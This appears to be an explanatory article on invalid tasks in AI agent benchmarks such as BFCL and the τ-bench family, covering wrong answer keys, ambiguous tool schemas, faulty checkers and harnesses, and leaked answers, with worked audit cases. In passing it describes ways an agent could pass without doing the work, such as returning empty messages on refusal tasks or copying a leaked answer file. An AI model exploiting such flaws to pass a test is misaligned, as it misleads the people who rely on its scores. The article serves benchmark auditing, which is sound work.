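# Invalid tasks in AI agent benchmarks: wrong answer keys, ambiguous tool schemas, harness faults and leaked answers

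## What does an agent benchmark task consist of, and what makes one invalid?

Agent benchmarks measure how well AI agents do practical work. An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools to do things like look up an order, change a booking or write a file, while a plain chatbot can only answer in text. A benchmark consists of tasks, often several hundred. In each task, the agent receives a request and tools for carrying it out, and its attempt is graded pass or fail. The agent's score is the share of tasks it passes, and AI companies publish these scores when they release new models.

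A benchmark score is only as accurate as the verdicts on individual tasks, and a fair number of these are wrong. Some tasks have a wrong answer key. Others have several good answers but accept only one, or run on software that breaks before the agent can finish. The benchmark can then fail an agent that did the task or pass one that did nothing.

Much of the research on such defects concerns two families of tasks. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) broadly tests whether a model can turn a request into the right use of a tool. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues at the company Sierra, 2025) puts the agent in the role of a customer-service representative who must talk to a customer and follow company rules.

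### The parts of a task

Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a partial re-implementation of the Berkeley suite, reproduces one of its simplest tasks. A user has a die that lands on six 60% of the time and asks for the odds of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The agent has one tool. Its *tool schema*, the machine-readable description of the tool, looks like this in shortened form:

```json
{
  "name": "calc_binomial_probability",
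  "required": ["n", "k", "p"],
  "parameters": {
    "n": {"type": "integer"},
    "k": {"type": "integer"},
    "p": {"type": "float"}
  },
  "description": "Calculates the probability of getting k successes in n trials."
}
```

The model answers with a *function call*, a structured request to run the tool with particular values:

```
calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)
```

The task stores this same call as its *answer key*. In other benchmarks the key may be the final state of a database, text that the agent has to say, or a complete reference solution. A *checker*, which can be a program or another language model, compares the agent's result with the key and gives the verdict. The *harness* is the software that starts the agent, passes its calls to the tools, handles errors and adds up the scores. A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt, with every message, call and tool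 output.

Tasks in τ-bench have more parts. Each has a starting state, which in the retail domain consists of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent can read and change this data only through 15 tools. A written policy sets out what the agent may do, for instance that a customer can return or exchange a delivered order only once. A language model, called the *simulated user*, plays the customer from a script that the agent never sees.

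In one retail task, the script has the model play Mei Davis, a customer who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of the two, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent has to learn this through conversation, find the order, notice the policy's limit and calculate the amounts. The answer key contains one database change (the return of the bottle, refunded to a particular credit card) and two strings, "54.04" and "41.64".

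### How BFCL reaches a verdict

The package page for Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* lists four releases. Version 1 tested single function calls, parallel calls and the choice among several tools. Version 2 added functions and requests from companies and open-source contributors, version 3 added multi-turn conversations, and version 4 added tests of web search, memory and sensitivity to format.

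For most single-turn tasks, the checker parses the model's call into an abstract syntax tree instead of running the tool. The tree shows which function the call names and what value it gives each argument. *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the checker then compares the function name and the arguments' names, types and values with those in the key. The key can list several accepted values for one argument. NVIDIA's *BFCL Evaluation Type* shows the keys in a separate folder named "possible_answer". For a request about Illinois, the key can accept both "Illinois" and "IL". If the key's writer included only one of them, a model that writes the other fails.

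This method takes few resources, and it works for tools that no one could run in a test, such as a company's private systems. But the people who write the keys must foresee every acceptable way of writing every argument.

The multi-turn tasks use simulated services instead: a file system, a trading account, a travel agency and five others. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-Bench*, read the code of the checker released in March 2026 and set out what it does after each turn of the user:

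1. It decodes the model's calls and executes them, in order, on one copy of the services.
2. It executes the reference calls from the answer key on a second copy.
3. It compares the public attributes of the two copies, which must be identical.
4. It looks for every result that the reference calls returned in this turn among the results that the model has obtained so far.

A turn also fails if the key contains calls and the model makes none, and the conversation passes only if every turn does.

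Under these rules, extra calls are not penalized as long as the final state is correct, so a model that deletes a file and recreates it scores the same as one that left it alone. The comparison ignores private attributes such as the file system's current directory, so a model can move to the wrong directory without penalty unless a later call exposes the mistake. The user is a fixed script that never answers questions, so a model that stops to ask "Shall I place this order?" has made no call in that turn and fails it.

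### How τ-bench reaches a verdict

τ-bench does not compare calls at all. When the conversation ends, the harness checks whether the database is identical to the one that the reference actions produce, and whether the agent's messages contain every required string. Yao and colleagues write the score as $r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$, where each factor is 0 or 1. In the Mei Davis task the agent may look up whatever it likes and word its replies freely. It passes if the return of the bottle is the only change to the database and if both "54.04" and "41.64" occur somewhere in what it told her.

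Such a check is fair only if there is exactly one correct final state. Yao and colleagues therefore wrote each user's script so that the policy would permit only one outcome. They drafted a script, let an agent attempt the task, read the trajectory, removed any ambiguity it exposed, and tried again. They ran each retail task more than 40 times and inspected every task with few or no successes. They also conceded that a pass might be "necessary but not sufficient" for real success, because an agent can make the right change without asking for the confirmation that the policy requires. A pass is not even necessary if the answer key is wrong, because an agent can then complete the task correctly and still fail the check.

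Sierra followed the original June 2024 suite with τ²-bench in June 2025 and τ³-bench in March 2026. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), the simulated user also has tools. For example, the agent may have to talk a telecom customer through changing a phone setting that the agent cannot change itself. τ³-bench tests spoken conversation and work with large collections of company documents. It also includes outside users' corrections to the older tasks.

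The later scoring is more elaborate. *SpeechGym* (2026), which reuses the τ²-bench evaluator to train voice agents, lists five pass-or-fail components:

- the final database matches the one that results from replaying the reference actions on a fresh copy;
- the agent's replies contain the required information;
- the agent called the required tools with correct arguments;
- the user's device ends in the expected state;
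- certain statements about the conversation hold, for example that the agent confirmed a refund.

Each task uses some of these components, and its score is the product of their scores. One defective component is therefore enough to fail an otherwise correct attempt.

The τ-bench family also reports a stricter figure, pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent trials of a task. Intermittent faults lower pass^k more than they lower the single-trial score. If the simulated user went off script in one conversation out of ten and made success impossible, a perfect agent would score 90% on single trials but only about 43% on pass^8 (0.9^8 ≈ 0.43).

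### Wrong verdicts and invalid tasks

A *false negative* is a correct attempt that the benchmark marks as a failure, and a *false positive* is a failed attempt that it marks as a success. To find such cases, someone has to judge the trajectory independently. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts do this for four tool-use benchmarks. Two of their cases come from τ²-bench.

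In one case, a customer asks the agent to cancel two flight reservations and give the total cost of the other upcoming flights. The two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, and the agent reports $708. It takes all five expected actions, and the database matches. The attempt is still marked as failed, a false negative, because the answer key requires the string "1628", a total that includes reservations the customer had asked to cancel. In the other case, a customer wants to return two orders, and the agent hands the conversation to a human colleague without calling the return tool. The agent passes because the answer key specifies no change to the database and nothing else in the task requires the return. The experts judged the attempt a failure, so the pass is a false positive.

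Both terms describe a single attempt. An *invalid task* is one whose verdicts do not reliably show whether the agent did what was asked. Some of those verdicts can still be correct. For example, an agent that had botched the cancellations would have rightly failed the flight task. A few plausible verdicts therefore do not prove that a task is valid.

A task can also mislead in a way that comparing verdicts with outcomes may miss. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the skill being tested. *Outcome validity* means that the verdict is positive if and only if the agent solved the task. The paper's example of a task validity failure is again from τ-bench, which includes requests that the agent must refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable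 ticket. The correct result is an unchanged database, so an agent that returns empty messages passes, even though it has looked up nothing and cannot read a fare rule.

BFCL contains a less obvious case. Two of its four multi-turn categories withhold something the model needs, either a tool or a detail of the user's request, and the suite's documentation says that the model should then ask for it. Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, found from the code that the answer key for that turn is empty and that the checker skips any turn with an empty key. In one task, the user wants to buy shares but does not name the company. The checker skips this turn whether the model asks which company or guesses a ticker and places the order. The guess can affect the verdict only through the state it leaves for later turns, and asking cannot affect it at all. BFCL once had a check for this turn,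 but its developers removed it after eight days, explaining that they would assess whether the model performs correctly once it has the information. The verdicts on the remaining turns may all be accurate, but they do not measure whether the model asks for missing information instead of guessing, which is what these categories exist to test.

### Five classes of defect

The defects that make a task invalid fall into five classes, based on which part of the task is at fault. One invented task can illustrate all five: a user asks an office assistant to book a meeting room for one hour on Tuesday at 3 pm.

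| Class | The room-booking task with this defect |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | The key contains a booking for Wednesday. |
| Underspecified request or schema | Two rooms are free and the user has no preference, but the key accepts only room B. Or the schema has a parameter "duration" without a unit, so that 1 and 60 are both sensible values. |
| Faulty checker | The key says "15:00" and the checker rejects "3 pm", although the booking tool treats them alike. |
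| Faulty harness, environment or simulated user | The booking tool times out and the harness counts this as the agent's failure. Or the simulated user asks for Thursday, against its script. |
| Leaked answer | A file with the expected booking lies in a folder that the agent can open. |

Unlike the other faults, a leaked answer can invalidate a task whose request, key and checker are all correct. The checker accurately passes the right booking, but the agent may have copied it, so the task lacks task validity. A model's exposure to tasks or answers, in training or during the test, is usually called *contamination*. Wrong keys and faulty checkers mostly damage outcome validity. An underspecified task damages task validity because a competent agent can pass it only by guessing what the author meant.

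Two published schemes for classifying benchmark defects cover many of the same defects. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang et al., 2026) presents BenchGuard, a tool that uses language models to find defects and sorts them into four categories with 14 subcategories. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi et al., 2026) presents Auto Benchmark Audit, which uses three axes.

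| Class | BenchGuard | Auto Benchmark Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | Ground truth: wrong logic or method; wrong data handling; output format that departs from the specification | Evaluation |
| Underspecified request or schema | Instruction: missing requirements; contradictions; task infeasible as written | Instruction |
| Faulty checker | Evaluation: bias towards one solution; mismatch with the specification; valid outputs not covered; wrong tolerance; randomness ignored | Evaluation |
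| Faulty harness, environment or simulated user | Environment: missing or conflicting dependencies; wrong file paths; resource limits | Environment |
| Leaked answer | No subcategory | No axis |

Some problems do not fit these categories neatly. Auto Benchmark Audit puts a mistaken key and a mistaken checker on the same axis, although they need different repairs. Contradictory requests are grouped with underspecified ones because the agent also has to guess which of two conflicting statements the key follows. An infeasible task may belong in a different category, because if the agent cannot finish for lack of a tool, the fault is in the environment.

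Neither scheme has an entry for the simulated user. BenchGuard reads the instruction, the reference solution, the evaluation script and the environment configuration, and it excludes open-ended conversational agents from its scope. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) reviewed 27 categories, those of BenchGuard and Auto Benchmark Audit plus ten from Vaghasiya and colleagues, and found none for a tool that reports a success that never happened. MedAgentBench, a benchmark built on simulated health records, has a tool that tells the agent each new entry was accepted and executed, but no code writes anything to the record, and the grader relies on that message. In the five classes, this is a faulty environment with a checker that does not detect the fault.

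### Why one defect can fit two classes

A verdict depends on several parts of a task, and changing any one of them would often correct a wrong verdict. Wang and colleagues give the example of a prompt that says "sort the records" while the test accepts only descending order by a second key that the prompt never mentions. The task author could fix this by adding the missing detail to the prompt, which suggests an underspecified request, or by making the test accept any sensible order, which suggests an overly specific answer key or a faulty checker. Wang and colleagues classify it as an instruction problem.

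When a defect could belong to either the instruction or the reference solution, BenchGuard attributes it to the instruction. It faults the reference solution only when the solution is wrong under every reading of the instruction. Tu and colleagues argue that task authors tend to regard their own unstated choices as obvious, so the defect is usually something they left out of the instruction. The rule is sensible, but a study that follows it will report more underspecified instructions and fewer wrong answer keys than one that doesn't, even on the same tasks.

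The rule also leaves some borderline cases open, such as two confirmed defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks. In one task, the instruction specifies one input file but the reference solution reads another. Tu and colleagues classify this as an instruction defect. In another, the instruction requires a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as text, but the evaluation script searches for ordinary drug names. They classify this as an evaluation defect. In both cases, two parts of the task contradict each other, and the label depends on which part the auditor would rather change.

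BenchGuard's instructions to its models include a more useful test for telling defects apart, which is whether one fix would make both findings disappear. If it would, there is one defect, and an auditor should report it once. Vaghasiya and colleagues describe the flight task's fault as an incorrect answer enforced by a brittle text search, which fits two classes of defect. Replacing "1628" with "708" in the key would have let the agent pass, while a more tolerant search for the wrong number would have changed nothing, so the defect is a wrong answer key. The test gives no such clear result for the task with two free meeting rooms, because the task's author can either name a room in the request or accept both in the key. Under BenchGuard's preference, this case counts as an underspecified request. If the key requires a booking for Wednesday when the user said Tuesday, the defect is a wrong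 key on any reading.

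## How do answer keys come to be wrong?

In τ-bench, the expected state of the database depends on a list of reference actions. The person who writes the list has to interpret the policy, choose the records, do the arithmetic and copy ten-digit item numbers, all without error. Any mistake becomes part of the expected result, so an agent that does the task correctly fails and one that makes the same mistake passes.

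Researchers at Amazon published a list of such mistakes in *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a study of which steps in an attempt decide whether it succeeds. Because their conclusions depended on the benchmark's scores, they reviewed all 165 airline and retail tasks by hand. They released the corrected tasks as *τ-bench Verified*, and their appendix shows the old and new answer keys side by side for 24 airline and 18 retail entries.

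### Keys that break the benchmark's own policy

In one retail task, a customer wants to exchange an item for the cheapest version available. The shop's policy allows an exchange only for a different option of the same product, but in the answer key the agent exchanges item 8069050545 for itself. Cuadron and colleagues changed the replacement to item 3609437808, the cheapest valid option. Under the old key, an agent that made this correct exchange would have failed. Two more retail keys contain the same error. One customer wants a 7-inch e-reader and another wants different boots, but in both keys the new item is the one the customer already has.

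A mistake in the airline domain does more harm, because it rewards a breach of the rules. When a flight is delayed, the policy lets the agent issue a compensation certificate only after changing or canceling the reservation. The customer in this task wants neither, but the key still requires the agent to send a $150 certificate. The correct result is an unchanged database, so an agent that follows the policy fails the task. A second airline key grants $50 to another customer who keeps the flight.

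Replaying a key does not reliably expose such errors, because the tools do not enforce every rule. The airline policy in *τ²-Bench* sets rules for flight changes and notes that the API "does not check these for the agent". One of them is that a modified reservation must keep its origin and destination. A key in the original suite breaks this rule by modifying a reservation directly to switch a customer to New York's JFK airport. Cuadron and colleagues replaced the modification with a cancellation and a new booking.

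Other keys leave out something the customer asked for. Three airline keys contained no actions, although one customer wanted to cancel a trip, another wanted to move one to later dates, and a third wanted a new ticket if changing the old one cost too much. With an empty key, every agent that completes the request fails, and an agent that does nothing passes.

Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) removed faulty airline tasks instead of repairing them, leaving 26 of the 50 in *τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Some of the excluded tasks have answer keys that require canceling flights against the policy or issuing certificates without the required steps. Others have wrong passenger details, values of the wrong type, ambiguous requests or dates that have already passed.

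The number of excluded tasks, 24, equals the number of airline entries in the Amazon appendix, and the Princeton page links to *SABER*, so the two lists are probably not independent. The 26 remaining tasks may also include some with defects. Cuadron and colleagues judged that 31 of the 50 airline requests lacked sufficient detail, so at least seven of those 31 are still in the subset.

### Wrong values and types

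A key can call for the right action and still contain a wrong detail. In one airline task, a customer splits a booking into three to use a separate discount certificate on each. The key lists Aarav Sanchez and Evelyn Wilson on two of the new tickets, but the travelers are Raj Sanchez and Liam Wilson. Another customer wants to pay with the gift card that has the smallest balance, but the key specifies a different card. A third key includes a charge for two suitcases that should travel free.

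Type errors are harder to spot by eye. If the key stores the text "2" where the tool would store the number 2, a person reading the two records may not notice the difference, but a program comparing them finds a mismatch.

Single-turn function-calling benchmarks are especially exposed to wrong values, because the key consists of little else. Agarwal and colleagues found this with ConFETTI, a benchmark from Amazon Web Services that consists of 109 conversations written by people. It divides them into 506 entries, each with a key for the next function call. The team wanted to use ConFETTI to train Switchcraft, a program that chooses which language model should handle a request, and noticed in early results that some of the keys did not fit the conversations. Their examples show how varied the errors were:

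| What the conversation calls for | What the key contained |
|---|---|
| Finding out what the customer's insurance covers | A call to a function that returns general policy information |
| The balance of a savings account | The number of the checking account |
| An email about a "white elephant" gift exchange | The subject line "Secret Santa RSVP" |
| An appointment at 4:20 pm Eastern time, which is 20:20 UTC | 09:20 UTC |
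| A date in the form year-month-day | "2024-04-09T24:00:00Z", which has the wrong format and an impossible hour |
| The distance to LaGuardia airport, the last of three to be compared | A search for flights to LaGuardia, with the distance still unknown |

To correct the set, Agarwal and colleagues gave GPT-5 every entry, along with the full conversation, the available functions and the existing key. The model labelled each key as the right or wrong next call, and for those it labelled wrong, it generated a replacement and an explanation. A human reviewer could then accept the replacement, decline it, or skip the entry and edit it by hand. The hand-edited entries were checked again in a second round.

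The review changed 71 keys, or 14.0% of the set. Of these, 21 had a wrong structured value, such as an account number; 14 had the wrong function; and seven had free text that did not match what the user had said. The other 29 had errors of format, time or logic. The team also edited the conversation in 86 entries, almost always because the user had given a date without a year and the key required a particular year. Nineteen entries needed both kinds of change, so the review altered 138 entries in total.

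The figure of 71 excludes any error that GPT-5 missed, because the reviewer never saw the keys it approved. After the correction, all eight models the team compared still failed on the same third of the 52 test set entries. Those conversations may be hard, or some of their keys may still be wrong.

Using one model as the verifier could also bias the answer keys towards the answers that model tends to give, and six of the eight models belong to the GPT-5 family. However, a small Qwen model scored best on the 52 entries, which is some evidence against a strong bias.

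Agarwal and colleagues found a more mechanical fault in the answer keys of Glaive, a collection of 83,814 function-calling examples. Some keys contained the placeholder "None" for functions that take no arguments, and others listed optional parameters with empty values. A model that correctly left these out would have failed. The team replaced the placeholders and deleted the empty parameters.

There is less evidence about BFCL's answer keys. Agarwal and colleagues also used BFCL, but they describe faults only in its checker and report no corrected keys. Vaghasiya and colleagues attribute their disagreements with BFCL's multi-turn verdicts mainly to how it compares states. Neither team reports reviewing BFCL's keys one by one, as was done for ConFETTI, so their results do not show that the keys are accurate.

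### Keys that dates, records or scripts contradict

A simulated service has a fixed current date and a fixed set of records, and the answer key has to agree with both. Princeton's list includes airline tasks that refer to past dates, which makes the requested actions impossible because an agent can't book a seat on a flight that has already left.

*SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) documents related faults in the banking domain of τ³-bench, where the agent serves bank customers and has to search 698 policy documents for the rules that apply. The paper presents a method for training agents on tasks that target their weaknesses, and a wrong key would give the agent the wrong reward. The team therefore replayed 2,572 failed attempts against their keys to look for tasks that no correct agent could pass.

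Four of the faults they list concern the key or the customer's script in a single task:

- **Task 82.** A customer reports a fraudulent charge on a debit card. The dispute rules require the agent to close the card, but the key leaves it open. The customer also gives the date of discovery as "today, January 9th", when the simulated date is November 14. The repair closes the card in the key and corrects the date in the script.
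- **Task 102.** A business account is open only to companies less than four years old. The customer refers to a company founded in late 2022, which makes it about three years old, but the key treats it as too old. The repair leaves the key alone and moves the founding date to November 2020.
- **Task 46.** If the agent mentions the outstanding balance on a card, the customer's script agrees to pay it. The key contains no payment, so an agent that does what the customer wants fails. In the repaired script, the customer declines to pay during the call.
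- **Task 69.** A customer wants the highest interest available on a savings account that refunds cash-machine fees. The key passes over the bank's Gold Account because the notes attached to the task say that it refunds no fees. The bank's documents grant up to $30 a month, and on the customer's $10,000 this account pays more interest than the one in the key. The repaired key opens a Gold Account.

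In tasks 46 and 102, the old key is correct once the customer's script changes. Someone who knew only the key and the policy would have found no error, because the contradiction was in what the customer said. Task 69's author instead appears to have misread the documents, and only someone who searched them again could have noticed.

The same search also found five faults in the tools and the checker, which affected many tasks at once. In eight tasks, for example, the tool that closes an account stores an optional reason in the database. No document specifies a reason and the keys contain none, so an agent that supplies one fails. Two of these eight tasks also involve a product called "Green Account (savings)" in the documents and "Green Account" in the database. An agent that uses the name from the documents creates an account that does not match the key.

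The three remaining faults had similar effects. The database recorded the customer's harmless look-ups and failed calls as changes. The tool that logs identity checks saved the time exactly as the agent typed it, so the same time written in another format counted as an error. One check compared structured arguments as plain text, so arguments that differed only in spacing could fail to match.

Wang and colleagues fixed three of these five by changing the tools, because no edit to a task could have done it. The other two fixes came from the benchmark's own repository.

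Searching through failed attempts can uncover keys that reject correct work, but it may miss a key like the $150 certificate, which lets a wrong attempt pass.

### A wrong target for the reply

Some keys also contain text that the agent has to tell the customer, and this text can be wrong even when the database part of the key is right. One example is Task 7 in τ²-bench, a flight task that requires the string "1628". Vaghasiya and colleagues list it under the retail domain, which must be a mistake, since the task is about flight reservations. One of the reservations, XEHM4B, also appears among the airline corrections in *SABER*.

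The required total is $920 higher than the agent's answer of $708. Vaghasiya and colleagues attribute the difference to the two reservations the customer wanted to cancel. They say the customer had asked for the cost of any *other* upcoming flights.

Their explanation is plausible, but their paper gives neither the prices of those two reservations nor the customer's full script. The case therefore depends on whether the script contains the word "other". If it does, the two canceled trips cannot belong in the total, and the key is wrong. If the customer instead asked for the cost of all upcoming flights before canceling anything, $1,628 could be a fair answer, and the fault would be an ambiguous request. Vaghasiya and colleagues italicize "other" when they describe the request, which suggests that they considered this point and found the word in the conversation.

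Cuadron and colleagues had criticized an older key for reservation XEHM4B for a different reason. The ticket was in basic economy, and the customer could cancel it only after an upgrade. The older key upgraded it to economy, while their corrected key upgrades it to business class. Their complaint was about the database change and the other was about the required reply, so fixing one would not have fixed the other.

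### Which corrections can change a verdict?

The 42 entries in the *SABER* appendix vary in severity. Some replace the expected outcome, some add a second acceptable outcome, and others only tidy the list of calls.

| Effect of the correction | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the expected outcome | 18 | 8 |
| Accepts a further outcome, such as another number of free bags | 3 | 2 |
| Changes only the order of calls, or the look-ups and calculations among them | 3 | 8 |

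The last group should have little effect on scores. In one retail task, the customer wants to cancel two orders, and the corrected key allows the agent to cancel either one first. But τ-bench compares the final database, which is the same in either order. Removing a look-up or a calculator call from the key doesn't change the database either. Counting all 42 entries as wrong keys would therefore overestimate the problem, especially in retail.

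A few of the corrections are open to dispute. In one airline task, a customer says that someone at the airline has already approved a cancellation by phone. In the old key, the agent looks up the reservation but doesn't cancel it. Cuadron and colleagues added the cancellation "to reflect the user's prior approval". But the agent has only the customer's word that it was approved, and the original task may have been meant to test whether the agent would believe the customer. If so, the old key was right and the correction introduced an error.

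Two other corrections remove cancellations from the answer key because the agent should first ask the customer which flight to cancel, or present the flight times. Either step is good service, but the checker checks only the final database state, not whether the agent asked first. If the customer answers and the agent then cancels the right flight, the database will not match the corrected key. The corrections work only if the script also keeps the customer from making a decision.

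Disputes like this are a reason to publish each change with its justification, as Cuadron and colleagues did. They also observed that τ²-bench had inherited the faults in the airline and retail domains because its developers had not updated those domains. The original suite was 21 months old by the time τ³-bench incorporated corrections from outside users.

### Why the errors arise

Many of the faulty keys look like a saved record of one person working through the task once. The old airline keys contain flight searches unrelated to the request and leftover sums such as "430+412-(136+109)". One retail key contains a calculator call whose only input is the number "164.28". These extra steps are harmless in themselves, but if that person misread a rule or overlooked a cheaper item, the mistake became part of the key too.

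The original developers tested their tasks with repeated trial runs, which are a good way to find answer keys that hardly any agent can match. Such runs are less effective when the key contains a mistake that agents also tend to make. An agent that compensates unhappy customers too readily will pass the $150 certificate task again and again, and a high pass rate gives reviewers little reason to check the task.

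Edits made after the key was written are another likely cause. In the task with the wrong passengers, only the first names are wrong, and the key to another task about the same reservation correctly has Raj and Liam. A change of names in the data could have caused this mismatch, and so could a copying error. The January date in the banking task and the two names for the Green Account also look like material from different versions. These are inferences from the finished files, because the audits do not trace the history of each key.

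Language models now write keys as well. In SENTINEL, a model first finds the relevant rules and then invents a customer, the customer's records and the calls that a correct agent should make. Wang and colleagues found that calls written in one pass can miss details or fail to match the arguments that the tools expect. Their program therefore executes the calls on a fresh copy of the environment before accepting a task, with three conditions:

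1. Every call must succeed.
2. The agent must be able to obtain every identifier it needs from the records or the conversation.
3. Every fact that the agent has to report must appear in the output of a tool.

If a condition fails, the model receives the error and tries again. Execution can catch a misspelled argument or a nonexistent account, but not a certificate that the tool issues even though the policy forbids it. A second review therefore compares the task with the full policy and rejects it unless there is exactly one correct outcome.

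In the largest batch of banking tasks that Wang and colleagues built this way, 932 of 1,107 attempts produced an accepted task. The same model, Kimi-K3, wrote and reviewed all of them. The reviewer had to consult the bank's documents itself, which should catch careless mistakes, but a model that consistently misunderstands a rule can write the wrong key and then approve it. Wang and colleagues seem to have expected some wrong keys to remain in the training tasks, because they instructed a model analyzing the agent's failures during training to set aside any that came from an inconsistent key.

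## When does a request or tool schema allow more than one correct call?

When the request and tool schema leave a choice open, more than one call can be correct. If the answer key accepts only the call its author chose, an agent that chooses differently is marked wrong even though its call is also correct.

### A calendar tool with three gaps

Suppose a user in New York asks an assistant to book a two-hour project review on March 4, 2027 at 3 pm. The assistant has one tool:

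```json
{
  "name": "create_event",
  "required": ["title", "date", "start_time", "duration"],
  "parameters": {
    "title": {"type": "string"},
    "date": {"type": "string", "description": "Date of the event"},
    "start_time": {"type": "string", "description": "Start time, HH:MM"},
    "duration": {"type": "integer", "description": "Length of the event"}
  }
}
```

The date is free text with no stated format, so "2027-03-04" and "03/04/2027" are both reasonable. The duration is a number without a unit, so it could be 2 (hours) or 120 (minutes). The start time has no time zone, so it could be "15:00" in New York time or "20:00" in UTC. These three independent choices give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 defensible calls.

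If the key accepts only one of these calls and nothing in the task favors any of them, an agent that understands the request perfectly passes one time in eight. More generally, let argument *i* have $n_i$ defensible values, of which the key accepts $a_i$. An agent that picks among them at random passes with probability

$$P = \prod_i \frac{a_i}{n_i}$$

| What the key accepts | Accepted calls | Chance of passing |
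|---|---|---|
| One date format, one unit, one time zone | 1 of 8 | 12.5% |
| Both date formats | 2 of 8 | 25% |
| Both date formats and both units | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| Both date formats, both units and both time zones | 8 of 8 | 100% |

Each extra value the key accepts doubles the chance that a correct attempt passes, but a key that covers two of the three gaps still fails half of all correct attempts. Fixing the schema works just as well. If the description of "duration" were "Length of the event in minutes", only four defensible calls would remain, and a key with a single call would pass a competent agent 25% of the time.

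Real models favor some conventions over others rather than choosing at random. For example, a model that writes the year first in 90% of its calls, gives durations in minutes in 80% and uses local time in 90% would pass about 65% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9) if the answer key follows the same conventions, and 0.2% of the time if the key follows the opposite ones. Repeating the task doesn't average this out, because the model favors the same conventions on every attempt. Its score therefore depends partly on how closely its usual conventions match the key's.

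A missing detail doesn't make a task ambiguous if something else determines the correct value. In the die-rolling task that Inspect Evals reproduces, the shortened schema describes the probability only as a decimal number, and the user says 60%. The correct value is still clearly 0.6, because a probability is by definition between 0 and 1.

### Optional parameters, nested objects and overlapping tools

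With an optional parameter, the agent also has to decide whether to supply a value at all. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a function that lists top players, with a parameter along these lines:

```json
"page": {"type": "integer", "description": "Page of results. Default is 0"}
```

In one BFCL task, GPT-5.3-chat requested 50 players and left out the `page` parameter. The answer key had the same limit and `page=0`. The two calls do the same thing, but the checker reported a missing parameter. A call that omits a parameter is harder to judge when the schema documents no default, because neither the agent nor the checker can determine whether the omission changes the result.

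Nested objects leave room for different structures as well as different values. If the calendar tool also took an attendee, its schema might contain only this:

```json
"attendee": {"type": "object", "description": "Contact details"}
```

When a schema doesn't name its fields, the agent has to invent the names. It could send an "email" field, an "email_address" field, or a "contact" object containing the address. An answer key can hardly list every variant, so the only real remedy is to name the fields in the schema.

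Two tools can also overlap:

```json
[
  {"name": "create_event", "description": "Adds an entry to the calendar"},
  {"name": "create_reminder", "description": "Alerts the user at a given time"}
]
```

For the request "Don't let me forget the dentist on Tuesday at 3 pm", a reminder tool or a calendar tool would do. This kind of ambiguity often arises by accident when a task's author adds irrelevant tools to make the choice harder. Decoys work best when they resemble the right tool, but one that is too similar can also be correct. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues, 2026) describes a program for generating function-calling examples that includes a safeguard against this. The program retrieves the 20 tools most similar to each request, and a language model then removes any that could plausibly answer the request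 on their own. If the model fails to remove a near-duplicate, the example still has two correct calls, but the answer key includes only one.

Sometimes more than one call is correct even when the schema has no gaps. Agarwal and colleagues describe a BFCL task in which a user wants the sales tax on purchases in Chicago, Sacramento and Portland. The agent must call the same function three times, and since no call depends on another, all six orders are correct. They also regard "CHI" as equivalent to "Chicago", which is less certain because a real tax service might reject the abbreviation. The checker doesn't run the function, so the benchmark contains no evidence of whether "CHI" would work.

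A tool's description can also be definite but wrong. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) compared *J-tau*, a Japanese version of the τ-bench tasks, with another Japanese version produced mainly by machine translation. In the machine-translated version, the tools' descriptions were in Japanese but the tools still required English values, so an agent that followed a description could make a call that the tool rejected.

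GPT-5.6 Sol then judged whether the agent, the simulated user or the benchmark itself had caused each failure. Out of 342 attempts at the retail tasks, it blamed the benchmark for this many failures:

| Agent | Machine-translated version | J-tau |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 54 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 56 | 6 |

Yano and colleagues attribute the retail failures mainly to the mismatch between descriptions and tools. The comparison does not isolate the effect of that mismatch, because J-tau also had adapted names, human review and repaired tasks. In the machine-translated version, for example, some look-ups failed because customers' names were in English in the database but in Japanese script in the conversation.

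### Requests that fit several records

In τ-bench, the schema can be clear and the request still incomplete. The airline tools take an identifier for the payment method:

```json
"payment_id": {"type": "string"}
```

The request "use the credit card" determines the identifier only if the customer has one credit card on file. With two cards there are two valid calls, each leaving a different final database, and the answer key matches only one. Cuadron and colleagues found this fault in τ-bench and describe it as typical of the retail tasks. They counted 53 of the 115 retail requests as lacking sufficient detail, in addition to the 31 airline requests mentioned earlier. They do not break these totals down by type, so the number of card cases is unknown.

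Yano and colleagues later found similar cases in the airline domain and changed four tasks to specify how the customer pays or receives a refund. None of their retail repairs concerned payment, perhaps because they worked from a version that already included some corrections. But two retail tasks were ambiguous in other ways. In one, the customer gave no reason for canceling an order, and the tool accepts either "no longer needed" or "ordered by mistake". The other described an item too loosely to identify it.

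In their view, success on the card tasks depends on chance rather than ability. An agent that chooses between two cards at random passes half of its attempts, which gives it a pass^4 score of about 6%.

Intermittent failures like these are also easy to miss. Yano and colleagues inspected the tasks by hand, ran each one three times with GLM-5.2, and concentrated on those it failed at least twice. When passing a task depends on a random choice between two cards, the model has only a 50% chance of failing it at least twice.

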